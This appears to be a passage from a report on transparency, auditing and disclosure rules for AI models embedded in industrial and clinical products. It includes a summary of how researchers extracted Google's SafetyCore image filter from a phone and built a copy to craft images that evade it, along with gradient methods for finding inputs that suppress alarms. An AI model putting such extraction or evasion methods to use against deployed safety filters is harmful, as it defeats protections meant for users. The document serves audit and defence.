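The LoBOX proposal helps vendors less than its title suggests. Herrera and Calderón list institutional secrecy among the causes of accidental opacity, so a vendor that simply withholds documentation would fail at the first stage. The vaccine comparison also depends on regulators having seen the manufacturer's trial data. Operators of embedded AI do not fit neatly into the framework's roles, because they are not developers but need to know more than a patient does. LoBOX is a theoretical framework, and its illustrations do not test whether it works.

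Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, put more weight on the user's skill. They write mainly about military commanders but apply the argument to other fields, including medicine. They argue that an experienced person can get to know an opaque system as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the small signs that show what it is likely to do and when it is near its limits. They don't think anyone could write this knowledge down as a set of rules. For example, an engineer who has worked with the generator monitor for five years might know that its score jumps after every cold start and means little for the next hour.

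Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. They imagine a commander who can handle the threats in front of her but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. If she has no simpler system and no colleague to share the work, she may be right to let an opaque system take over a narrow task such as intercepting missiles. Otherwise she should leave it off, and if she finishes the day with plenty of judgement to spare, she handed over too much.

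This standard is hard to meet with embedded AI. The commander can decide whether to deploy the system, but a small clinic may find the model already running in its record software. Operators can also get to know a system only if it stays the same. A dog handler would notice if the dog were replaced, but an engineer may not notice that the model behind a familiar screen has changed. People also learn judgement from feedback, and an engineer gets little of it if a bearing fails once in ten years.

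Wood and Rebera offer judgement as a complement to technical measures, and they accept that explanations can help a commander decide what limits to set. Their argument may justify using a model that nobody can fully understand, but it doesn't justify withholding information that would help people use it well.

### How well secrecy works on phones

The property and security arguments assume that keeping a model closed keeps it secret. Phone apps are a good place to check this assumption because they are easy to obtain.

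In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models. The researchers used simple methods to recover the models from 66% of the protected apps they tested.

These figures are at least five years old, and a more recent one is indirect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, built a tool that lets an app store add a watermark to a model, a hidden mark that helps the owner prove that a copy is stolen. The tool has to extract the model before it can mark it. It watermarked models in 327 of 403 Android apps (81%), including apps for recognising skin cancer and banknotes. The extraction rate for these apps should be at least that high, because the tool may have extracted some models and then failed to mark them, but it could differ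 for other apps.

Encryption does stop some attempts. In a small pilot for the same study, the method Sun and colleagues had used failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Watermarks might make secrecy less important, since a vendor that could prove a copy was stolen would have less to lose by letting customers read the model.

Two reviews from 2026 find that current defences are incomplete. In their survey of AI on phones, Huang and colleagues conclude that each defence gives only partial protection and has drawbacks, such as slower performance or harder deployment. They also find that many published attacks rely on strong assumptions about the product under attack. A successful laboratory attack therefore does not show that most products are exposed to it.

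*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways around software and hardware isolation. Small industrial devices may be harder to protect than phones. An earlier survey it cites found that strong measures such as obfuscation, which scrambles a program, need too much computing power for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in many sensors and appliances. Some hardware protections remain practical on these chips.

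By the review's count, researchers have worked more on protecting the vendor's property than on protecting the people who depend on the model's answers. About half of the proposed defences are meant to prevent theft of the model or other intellectual property, although only about a quarter of the attack papers concern such theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers are about altering inputs to fool a model, but the reviewers found no defence paper for that problem.

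### SafetyCore

One of those attacks worked against SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024 to check images for sensitive content such as nudity. Google Messages uses the service to blur such images and warn the user. The model runs on the phone so that private pictures do not have to go to a server.

Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found the model on a Pixel 6 phone, stored unencrypted in a common file format. They work for Skyld, a French company that sells protection for AI models, so they had a commercial reason to show that models need it. They worked out the model's task from its structure and outputs. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores. Explicit pictures raised some of the scores above 0.5, while the scores for harmless pictures stayed below 0.5.

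Google had reduced the precision of the weights, but the researchers still built a copy with no significant difference in behaviour. They then used the copy to alter images so that the real filter gave the wrong answer, which made the protection ineffective. NeuroDeX did much worse with some compiled programs of reduced precision.

This is good evidence for BSA's security argument, since the weights helped outsiders defeat the model. It is also evidence that an unpublished model does not stay secret once it is on people's phones. The same access let the researchers find out what the filter takes in and returns, which a phone's owner cannot learn from a blurred picture.

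### Whom closure restricts

When a model runs on a device, keeping it closed often restricts law-abiding operators more than determined attackers. A power company that has accepted a licence like Siemens' would risk breaking its contract if it decompiled the monitor. A thief or a hostile government would ignore the licence and try to extract the model. Extraction may be harder in industry than on phones. Apps are often free, while a turbine controller is expensive and may be difficult to take apart, though a well-funded attacker could buy one.

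A vendor could respond to the same evidence by becoming more cautious. If people can copy a model so easily, every readable copy the vendor hands out adds to the risk, and keeping the model on the vendor's own servers is much safer. Unless someone breaks in, customers and attackers see only the outputs, so the extraction figures from phones do not apply. If the vendor of the generator monitor moved its model to a server for this reason, the model would be safer from theft, but the plant would no longer have even a locked copy on its own equipment.

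## The case for disclosure, logs and an off switch

A plant can get a good deal of control over the generator monitor without having its model's weights. It can ask the vendor which machines supplied the training data, keep a record of every reading and score, and insist on a way to turn the model off. On this view, the argument over weights is mostly a distraction. When an engineer has to decide whether a score of 82 justifies opening up a generator, a note that the vendor never tested the model on hydrogen-cooled machines is more useful than several thousand unlabelled weights.

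The approach also avoids most of the vendors' objections. A rival could not rebuild the model from a list of training machines, and turning a model off does not alter the version that the vendor tested. But the operator has to take the vendor's word for much of its information about the model.

### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance on operational technology, which contains the fictional generator case, describes this approach. In it, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to demand transparency from vendors, and they list what to ask for. The first column below follows their list. The other two use invented terms to show how a plant might apply it to the monitor.

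| What to ask for | A possible clause for the generator monitor | What the plant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the AI features | The vendor lists every function that uses a learned model and describes its output | Engineers know that the risk score comes from a model and the over-temperature alarm does not |
| A software bill of materials and the model's supply chain, including where the model runs | The vendor names the model's developer and states whether any readings leave the site | The plant can tell whether a flaw in another company's model affects it |
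| Notice of bad advice | The vendor reports within five days any sign that the model gives wrong or dangerous advice | Engineers can go back over earlier scores |
| A policy on data use | The vendor may use readings to fix faults but needs consent to train on them | The plant's operating patterns stay private |
| Offline running | The monitor works for 30 days without an internet connection | The control room keeps its monitor during a network failure |
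| A way to disable AI features | The plant can turn off the score and keep the sensor readings and fixed alarms | Engineers can drop the model without losing the product |

The list does not include the weights. The agencies come closest when they suggest that operators explore, where possible, interpretable models or tools that make decisions easier to understand.

The clause on data has a drawback. Vendors learn what a failing bearing looks like from their customers' data, and if every plant refused to share it, vendors would have little new data for the next version.

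The list also omits advance notice that the vendor will replace the model, though it covers notice that the model gives bad advice. A plant could ask for 60 days' warning of an update, a period in which it can run both versions side by side, and a promise to keep the old version for five years. It could also ask the vendor to log the version number with every score. Otherwise, an update may make the plant's own tests out of date without anyone there knowing.

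Operators can follow some of the advice with little help from the vendor. The agencies want them to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to keep timestamped logs of inputs and outputs. Many plants already store sensor readings in a database called a historian. If the monitor takes its readings from the historian, the plant can keep them and save the monitor's scores alongside, even if the vendor provides no log. A year of eight-byte readings from 300 sensors, sent every five minutes, takes up only about 250 megabytes, although raw vibration recordings would need far more.

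A log also lets engineers monitor the model without seeing inside it. In one of the agencies' examples, the operator checks a maintenance model with statistical process control, an old factory method for spotting outliers. Suppose generator 2's daily score averaged 20 in a healthy year, with a standard deviation of 4. Engineers commonly set limits three standard deviations either side of the average, here 8 and 32. A score of 40 is well below the alarm threshold of 70, but it is outside these limits and would prompt someone to check the machine, the sensors and the model. So would a score of 3, even though the panel would show it as green. The method does not identify whether the machine, the sensors or the model is at fault, and it may miss a fault that hardly changes the score.

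The agencies call it vital for operators to know how often the system raises false alarms compared with how often real faults occur. The calculation is short:

share of alarms that are real = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the share of failures the model detects, f is the share of healthy periods in which it raises a false alarm, and b is the base rate, the share of periods that end in a failure. Take a monitor that detects 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy months, at a plant where a generator fails in one month out of 100. Only 31% of its alarms will be real. At a plant with older machines and a base rate of 5%, the share rises to 70% with no change to the model. So a vendor that discloses only the share of alarms that proved correct at other sites has told the plant very little. The vendor needs to disclose d and f, and the plant needs to work out b from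 its own records.

### Turning the model off

The agencies advise operators to set limits for safe behaviour and to decide in advance when to go back to a system without AI. The plant might go back if a routine inspection finds a fault that the monitor missed, or if the score stays high for a week while every other instrument gives normal readings.

An off switch is useful only if something else can take over. A plant that falls back on fixed limits gives up some early warning, as the hydropower alarm showed. The plant also needs people who can still do the job by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lose manual skills if they rely on AI, and suggest training them to check its output against other sensors and what they see and hear themselves.

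Much of the remaining advice fits AI into procedures that plants already have. If a model only gives recommendations, the plant can send them through its normal change management, so that "inspect generator 2 within 30 days" becomes a work order that an engineer approves or rejects. The agencies are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They want human checkpoints there, and they think language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. Incident plans should cover failures of the AI as well as attacks on it, and explain how to bypass or replace it. Operators should try new systems on test equipment before connecting them to the plant.

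The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary, and it gives a plant no new power over a vendor that refuses. The contributors they credit include BP, which runs a lot of industrial equipment, and sellers of network and security products such as Cisco and Fortinet, but none of the companies named is a major maker of turbine controllers. A large utility may get most of these clauses by making them a condition of a tender, but a small waterworks that buys one controller every ten years probably won't get them.

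### What a bill of materials can show

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a product and where they came from. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a common component, because operators can search their lists instead of contacting every vendor. A typical entry includes the component's supplier, name, version and hash, and the other components it depends on.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If the vendor changes a single weight, the hash changes too. An engineer who cannot read the installed file can still calculate its hash and compare it with the one on the list. If the vendor has compiled the model into the rest of the software, the hash covers the whole program, so it also changes when the vendor alters something unrelated to the model, such as a screen colour.

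CISA and ASD's ACSC treat AI as software, so in their view the minimum entries are the same for both. For possible additions they refer to a paper by the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for these lists, already have fields for models and datasets. An AI SBOM for the generator monitor might add:

- the model's name, version and developer, and any earlier model from which the developer built it
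- the precision of the weights in the version that runs on the device
- the datasets used in training, their owners and the years they cover
- the place where the model runs.

An auditor can use the precision to check whether a copy of the model matches the one on the device. If several vendors have built products on the same earlier model and a researcher finds a backdoor in it, each plant can use the entry for that model to check whether its own product is affected.

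A list of this kind cannot show how well the model works. An operator can't tell from an entry such as "readings from 152 generators" whether any of the generators had a failing bearing. The list also can't prove which version produced a particular score; that requires a log. For a hosted model, the list may be out of date the day after the vendor issues it. It also can't include anything the vendor doesn't know.

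### A disclosure rule for US hospitals

In health care, the US government went further and made disclosure compulsory, though it has now changed its mind. Its 2024 rule, HTI-1, required vendors of certified record software to show users the source attributes of their predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, by the end of that year. Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) puts the number of attributes at 31. They include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data, its test results and the plans for maintaining it. According to a health technology association's summary, HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the vendor also had to describe uses outside the tool's scope. The software had to present all this in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

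The rule suited embedded AI well. As ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains, it covered any predictive tool that the vendor supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company had developed the tool. A hospital could therefore get facts about a model even if it had no contract with the model's developer. HTI-1 did not require vendors to disclose the weights. For some attributes, including external validation (tests on data from a site not involved in building the model), the vendor could state that no information was available.

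In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), published that December, ONC was encouraging clinicians to tell their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" A year later it proposed to abolish them. ONC (2025) wrote in the Federal Register that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals decide which tools to use, and gave four reasons:

1. Vendors had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed even one attribute, or that the rule had led anyone to remove or test a poor algorithm.
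2. The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction alone.
3. The rule applied to certified record software, but not to many other companies selling similar AI to hospitals.
4. Vendors had complained that the requirements were a burden and held back innovation.

ONC also cited a January 2025 presidential order that told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI order. But it acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before the earlier order was issued.

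The argument about low use is weaker than it sounds. ONC cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, whose members had to comply with the rule, for its claim about clinicians. The requirement was then less than four months old. ONC quotes usage figures from vendors' test reports for another feature in the same proposal, such as the 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled between different records. It gives no such figures for source attributes, so it is unclear whether clinicians didn't open the pages or their use wasn't recorded.

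The number of clinicians who read a disclosure may be the wrong measure of its usefulness. A nurse has no reason to read about training data before answering a sepsis alert, but the committee that decides whether to switch the tool on might read about it once, and its decision would cover thousands of patients.

The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change, using evidence from an inquiry into hospital algorithms that it opened in August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and reported that important information was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias. The department also cites a survey of members of the Coalition for Health AI, which includes health systems and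 technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

This is good evidence that hospitals lack information and want more of it, but it doesn't show that they use it once they have it. The inquiry began before the source attributes existed, and it takes little effort to say in a survey that transparency is important. The department's answer to low use was to improve the disclosures, not to abolish them. It also conceded that inadequate or misleading disclosures would help little, citing a health AI company that had settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products.

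The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal and gave way on much of it. The final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 first proposed. But from 28 December 2026, certified software no longer has to provide the source attributes or let users change them, and vendors no longer have to meet the existing requirements for managing the risks of their predictive tools (National Law Review, 2026). ONC again relied on vendors' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

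Commenters had warned that deregulation would shift the burden from vendors to hospitals, which would have to check products themselves and negotiate to keep the functions they had. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC replied that customers probably already pay for these functions, and that if vendors start to charge for them separately, the price will at least be visible. ONC assumes that vendors will invest their savings instead of cutting prices.

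HTI-5 doesn't require vendors to take down pages they have already written, and a hospital can ask for the same facts in its next contract. The National Law Review advises vendors to check what duties they still have under customer contracts, medical device rules and anti-discrimination laws. Certified software must still let authorised staff choose which predictive tools to activate, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), although HTI-5 narrows the range of data this requirement covers. Hospitals, however, no longer have a guaranteed right to the facts they would need to choose well. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it is unclear whether that would bring new disclosure requirements.

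### European law and American banks

The EU's AI Act includes similar requirements, but they do not apply yet and will cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act calls a system's supplier the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In this report's examples, these are usually the vendor and the operator.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, where appropriate, its training data and how to interpret its logs. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses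 a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers. Providers and deployers already have a duty to support staff in learning about AI.

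A product already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The cut-off has moved along with the deadlines, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A controller installed in early 2027 could therefore run for many years without the instructions that Article 13 requires. The generator monitor might never need them. Annex III covers safety components in the electricity supply, which could include a model that shuts down a turbine to prevent an accident, but probably not one that only advises the maintenance crew.

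US bank regulators have dealt with bought models for longer. Their current advice is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026. The regulators accept that a bank may not get a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still regard validating the model as an important part of managing its risks. They say good practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its outputs with what later happens. They do not explain how a bank can understand data it has never received, though presumably it has to rely on the vendor's documents.

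One of their suggestions is that a bank compare a model with others when evaluating its theory is impractical. This would also work well in a power station. The plant could fit a simple regression to its own temperature and vibration readings and run it beside the monitor. If the two disagreed widely, the engineers would know to investigate, though they wouldn't yet know which was wrong.

The bank guidance has become weaker. The 2011 version told banks to expect test results from vendors and to have a plan in case a vendor stopped supporting a model. The new version omits both instructions, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the guidance's expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion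 in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not cover an office assistant like Copilot. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the two other agencies, announces plans to ask for views on how banks use AI, including these newer kinds.

### A one-page record for generator 2

If the plant gets every clause it asked for and keeps good logs, its engineers might have a page like the one below on the day the panel shows 82. All the entries are invented.

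| Question | Entry in the record | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the product contain? | Monitor 4.2. A learned model produces the risk score; the over-temperature alarm uses a fixed limit | Yes |
| Who made the model, and where does it run? | A named subcontractor; on the monitoring unit, with no internet connection | Yes |
| Which version gave the score? | Version 3.1, installed on 4 May. The file's hash matches the vendor's list | Yes |
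| Which machines supplied the training data? | 140 air-cooled and 12 hydrogen-cooled generators, 2015–2023 | Partly: it does not show how many of the 12 failed |
| How well did the model do in tests? | It warned of 18 out of 20 failures and gave false alarms in 2% of healthy months | Partly: these were other companies' machines |
| What were the readings and scores? | Full log for 12 months. The score rose from 24 to 82 in nine days | Yes |
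| Do other instruments agree? | A hand-held meter confirms high vibration at one bearing | Partly: it confirms the vibration, not the cause |
| Has the vendor reported bad advice? | One notice: scores run high for an hour after a cold start | Only for problems the vendor has found |
| Who can turn the model off, and what takes over? | The shift engineer; fixed alarms and weekly vibration checks | Yes |
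| Which readings pushed the score to 82? | No entry | **No** |
| Would the score fall if one suspect sensor were wrong? | No entry. The product has no test mode | **No** |
| Which kinds of fault does the model miss? | The vendor lists none | **No** |

The page is probably enough for this alarm. The model runs on site and its version is known, so an overnight update can't explain the jump. The generator has been running for weeks, which rules out the cold-start problem. At one failure per 100 months, only about three alarms in ten would be real, but the hand-held meter's reading makes a real fault much more likely, and the crew can start with the bearing.

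The test included only 20 failures, so a score of 18 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. No contract clause can narrow that range if the vendor has never seen more failures. Only evidence from products in use can show whether facts like these help operators catch faults.

The page is much less useful when the score is high but every reading looks normal. A model can react to an unusual combination of readings, such as a slightly warm bearing when the load is low, even though neither reading would worry an engineer on its own. The log would then give the crew 300 ordinary-looking lines and no hint about where to start. They could inspect the whole machine, which is expensive, or ignore the alarm.

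The log also can't explain why the model failed to raise an alarm. If the rotor develops an intermittent short circuit like the one that went unnoticed for 78 days, the log will contain 78 days of low scores, all correctly recorded and all from the right version of the model. The off switch doesn't help either, because nobody has a reason to use it. If the vendor supplied a spare unit, investigators could replay the readings afterwards and find that the model had missed the fault. To find out why, and whether it would miss the next one, someone would have to examine how the model turns readings into scores.

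## The case for opening the model's internals

Suppose the generator monitor calculated its score with a formula short enough to read:

score = 2v + t − 3m

Here v is vibration and t is temperature, both on a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (severe). The third input, m, is a maintenance tag that a technician sets to 1 before working on the machine and back to 0 afterwards, perhaps because the work shakes the sensors and used to cause false alarms. The alarm sounds when the score is above 1.5.

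A failing bearing gives v = 0.9 and t = 0.6. With the tag at 0, the score is 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 and the alarm sounds. If the technician forgot to switch the tag back, the score is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6 and the alarm stays silent. It would stay silent however bad the fault became, because even v = 1 and t = 1 give a score of 0 while the tag is on.

The plant might have tested the monitor on recordings of 300 real failures before relying on it. If the tag was at 0 in all of them, the monitor could have caught every failure, and the tests would have missed the problem. Anyone who could read the weights would see the problem at once, because the weight of 3 is as large as the weights of 2 and 1 combined.

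The example makes the case for white-box access look easier than it is. A list of inputs would have been enough, because an operator who knew only that the tag was an input could have switched it on and run one more test. A deep network also has no single coefficient like the −3. The tag might feed into 64 units, with a different weight for each, and its effect on the score would depend on vibration, temperature and every other reading.

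### What a finite number of tests can establish

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that testing a model from the outside is not enough. A tester can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can guarantee how the system will behave on untried inputs without further assumptions. There are too many possible inputs to test them all. Even if each of the 310 sensors on the hydrogen-cooled generator could only read "high" or "low", there would be about 2 × 10⁹³ combinations.

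Engineers usually assume that future cases will resemble the ones they tested. If a monitor catches all of n failures in a test, they can then say with 95% confidence that:

miss rate ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 failures, the limit on the miss rate is about 1%, which many buyers would accept. But that limit applies only to failures like those in the test, which all happened with the tag at 0. With the tag on, the miss rate is 100%, and buyers could not detect this from the 300 results.

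Casper and colleagues give several other reasons not to rely on queries. The results depend on which inputs the tester chooses, and a vendor who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test does reveal a failure, it gives little idea of the cause, so the usual remedy is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may not fix the problem.

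In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for measuring how often a sepsis score is right, since a hospital would learn that faster by testing the score on a thousand past patients than by examining the model's weights. It is much weaker for finding out what would make the score wrong.

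The current version of the argument is more cautious. Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, describe four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A first-level audit lasts a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on black-box queries and what the company says. The second level adds staff interviews, partial access to the model's internals, and a check that the audited model is the one in use. Auditors get full white-box access only at the third level.

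They recommend the first level as a minimum for these developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged that the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible, but thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. They therefore treat white-box access as something to develop for the highest stakes, but still see some value in an audit without it.

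They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about a whole system from one part of it. For example, the vendor could delete −3m from the formula but add a rule to the surrounding software that sets the vibration reading to 0 while the tag is on. The failing bearing would then score 0.6, and the alarm would still be silent. An inspector who examined only the weights would find nothing wrong.

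### Using weights to search for failures

Weights can be useful even when nobody can interpret them. A computer that has them can calculate gradients, the output's sensitivity to each input. In the formula the gradients are always 2, 1 and −3. In a network they vary from one set of readings to the next, but one pass backwards through the network gives all of them. An inspector can use them to hunt for a missed alarm:

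1. Start with a recording of a real failure that sets off the alarm.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score for every input.
3. Change the inputs slightly in the direction that lowers the score, keeping them within values the machine could produce.
4. Repeat until the alarm stops, then ask an engineer whether those readings could occur in practice.

In the example, the tag has the largest gradient, so the search would lead the inspector to it first. They wouldn't need to suspect the tag or understand any of the model's weights.

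A tester without the weights can estimate gradients by nudging one input at a time. With 310 sensors, each step takes 310 extra queries. Those take moments on a fast test copy, but nearly 26 hours if the only spare unit accepts a reading every five minutes. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.

How much an inspector gains from access to gradients depends on the type of product. Gradient methods dominate research on fooling image models because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. They are harder to apply to text, where words can't change that way, and some methods that use only queries are competitive with them on language models. Sensor readings are more like pixels than like words, so gradients would probably help an inspector more with the generator monitor than with an office assistant.

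An inspector who has the weights can also briefly retrain a copy of the model. With a language model, this can show whether an ability that the developer tried to train away is still there. A power station's operator would learn very little from this test.

### Attribution

Attribution divides one output among the model's inputs. The one-line formula can be divided this way without a special method. When the tag hides the failing bearing, vibration contributes +1.8, temperature +0.6 and the tag −3. In a network, the contributions can interact.

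Suppose one part of a network computes v + t but cannot go above 1. For the failing bearing, v + t would be 1.5, so the output is 1. A slight change in either reading leaves the output at 1, which makes both gradients zero. Taken alone, they would suggest that neither reading mattered. A method called integrated gradients gets round this:

1. Choose a baseline, here a healthy machine with v = 0 and t = 0, for which the output is 0.
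2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the real readings, calculating the gradients on the way. The output reaches 1 two-thirds of the way along, when v = 0.6 and t = 0.4, and stays there.
3. Average the gradients. Each is 1 for two-thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3.
4. Multiply by the change in each reading. Vibration gets 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and temperature gets 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which add up to the output of 1.

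Someone with only black-box access can do something similar by adding the readings one at a time. Vibration raises the output by 0.9 if it is added first and by 0.4 if added second, an average of 0.65. Temperature gets the remaining 0.35. Both calculations are valid, but the first gives vibration 60% of the credit and the second gives it 65%. A different baseline would change both results.

The record for generator 2 did not show which readings pushed the score to 82. Attribution could rank the readings by their influence on the score, so the crew would at least know where to start when all 300 look ordinary. The ranking would describe the model's calculation rather than the state of the bearing, and Casper and colleagues warn that attributions made from queries alone are often misleading.

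### Probes

A probe tests whether a particular piece of information is present inside a network. An inspector who wanted to know whether the monitor registers short circuits in the rotor would go through these steps:

1. Collect recordings from generators with and without a short circuit.
2. Run them through the network and save the activations of one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from those activations alone.
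4. Test the classifier on recordings from generators that it has not seen.

If the classifier does well, information about short circuits reaches that layer. This would help explain a fault like the one that went unnoticed for 78 days. If the middle layer contained information about the short circuit but the score stayed low, the problem lies in a later step, such as the calculation of the score. If the layer contained no such information, the sensors or the earlier layers probably lost the signal.

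A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To check that, the inspector can alter the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the score changes. The inspector also needs many examples of the fault. A single plant might have only one short circuit in its records, and a probe trained on that could easily learn to recognise the season or the load instead.

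Failed probes can be informative too. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. It is not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

### Sparse autoencoders

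An inspector has to know what to look for before training a probe, but a sparse autoencoder helps find things nobody thought to look for. It addresses the problem that one unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, such as a cold start and a worn bearing, so its activation has no single meaning.

Like the autoencoder in the generator monitor, it learns to rebuild its input. But its input is another network's activations, and its middle layer is wide instead of narrow. It might turn 100 activations into 1,000 "features", nearly all of which are zero at any one time. The procedure is as follows:

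1. Record one layer's activations for a very large number of inputs.
2. Train the sparse autoencoder to make the following total small, where λ is a number that sets how strongly to discourage active features:

   total = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

3. For each feature, find the inputs that activate it most strongly. If they are all cold starts, label it "cold start".
4. Switch the feature off, rebuild the activations without it and see how the output changes.

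If a feature labelled "maintenance" lowered the score whenever it was active, an inspector would have found the tag problem without knowing that the tag existed. But the label is a person's guess from examples, and the rebuilt activations never quite match the originals. In 2024, Casper and colleagues described sparse autoencoders as a recent attempt to study large language models more thoroughly, and called thorough analysis at that scale an open challenge.

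### What an inspector would need

An inspector could have the model's weights from the vendor and still be unable to do most of this. To inspect the generator monitor effectively, they would need seven things.

| Requirement | What it is for | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture that match the deployed version | Calculating gradients and running the other tools on the model that produces the scores | The inspector studies a full-precision original that behaves differently from the version on the device |
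| Exact preprocessing and thresholds | Connecting the model's numbers to real measurements and alarms | A weight of 2 means nothing, because nobody knows what it multiplies |
| A way to read activations | Probes and sparse autoencoders | The inspector can see what goes in and comes out, but not where a signal disappears |
| A test copy isolated from live equipment | Replaying old alarms and trying dangerous readings safely | Nobody can find out what the monitor does when a bearing overheats |
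| Version attestation | Proving which model produced a disputed score | The vendor and the plant argue about whether they are examining the right model |
| Computing power | Running the model and the tools as often as the tests require | The inspector checks a handful of cases |
| Trained staff | Choosing the tests and judging what the results mean for the machine | The plant has a ranked list of sensors that nobody can interpret |

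Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Suppose the software divides vibration in millimetres per second by 10, so that a reading of 9 becomes v = 0.9. If an update divides by 20 instead but leaves the weights unchanged, v becomes 0.45. With t = 0.6 and the tag at 0, the score falls from 2.4 to 1.5, which is not above the threshold, so the alarm doesn't sound.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define version attestation as a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. A version number in a log is not enough. Protected hardware could provide this link by hashing the model it loads and signing a record of the hash, the input, the output and the time. An auditor could then check the signature without seeing the model's weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the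 Model* (2026) has a similar aim for public funding decisions. Auditors should be able to verify that an agency used the configuration it declared, without applicants learning anything that would help them game the scoring.

The computing power needed depends on the model. An autoencoder that narrows 310 readings to 64 values and then 8, then expands them back to 64 and 310, has about 40,000 weights and would run on any laptop. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs two terabytes just to store them.

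Staff may be the hardest thing for a small operator to find, because the job requires someone who understands both neural networks and generators. AI could do part of this work. For example, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra, a language model, as the auditor.

For most operators, the isolated test copy is probably the first thing to ask for. The vendor can supply it as a locked unit with encrypted weights, and it lets the plant choose the inputs, which the plant often can't do otherwise. A test copy would have been enough to discover the maintenance tag, if someone had thought to try it.

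### Inspectors who act for the operators

Few waterworks or clinics could use all seven items if a vendor offered them. An outside inspector could have the access instead and report to the operators. This would also reduce the vendors' worry about leaks, since one organisation would see the model rather than several hundred. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard.

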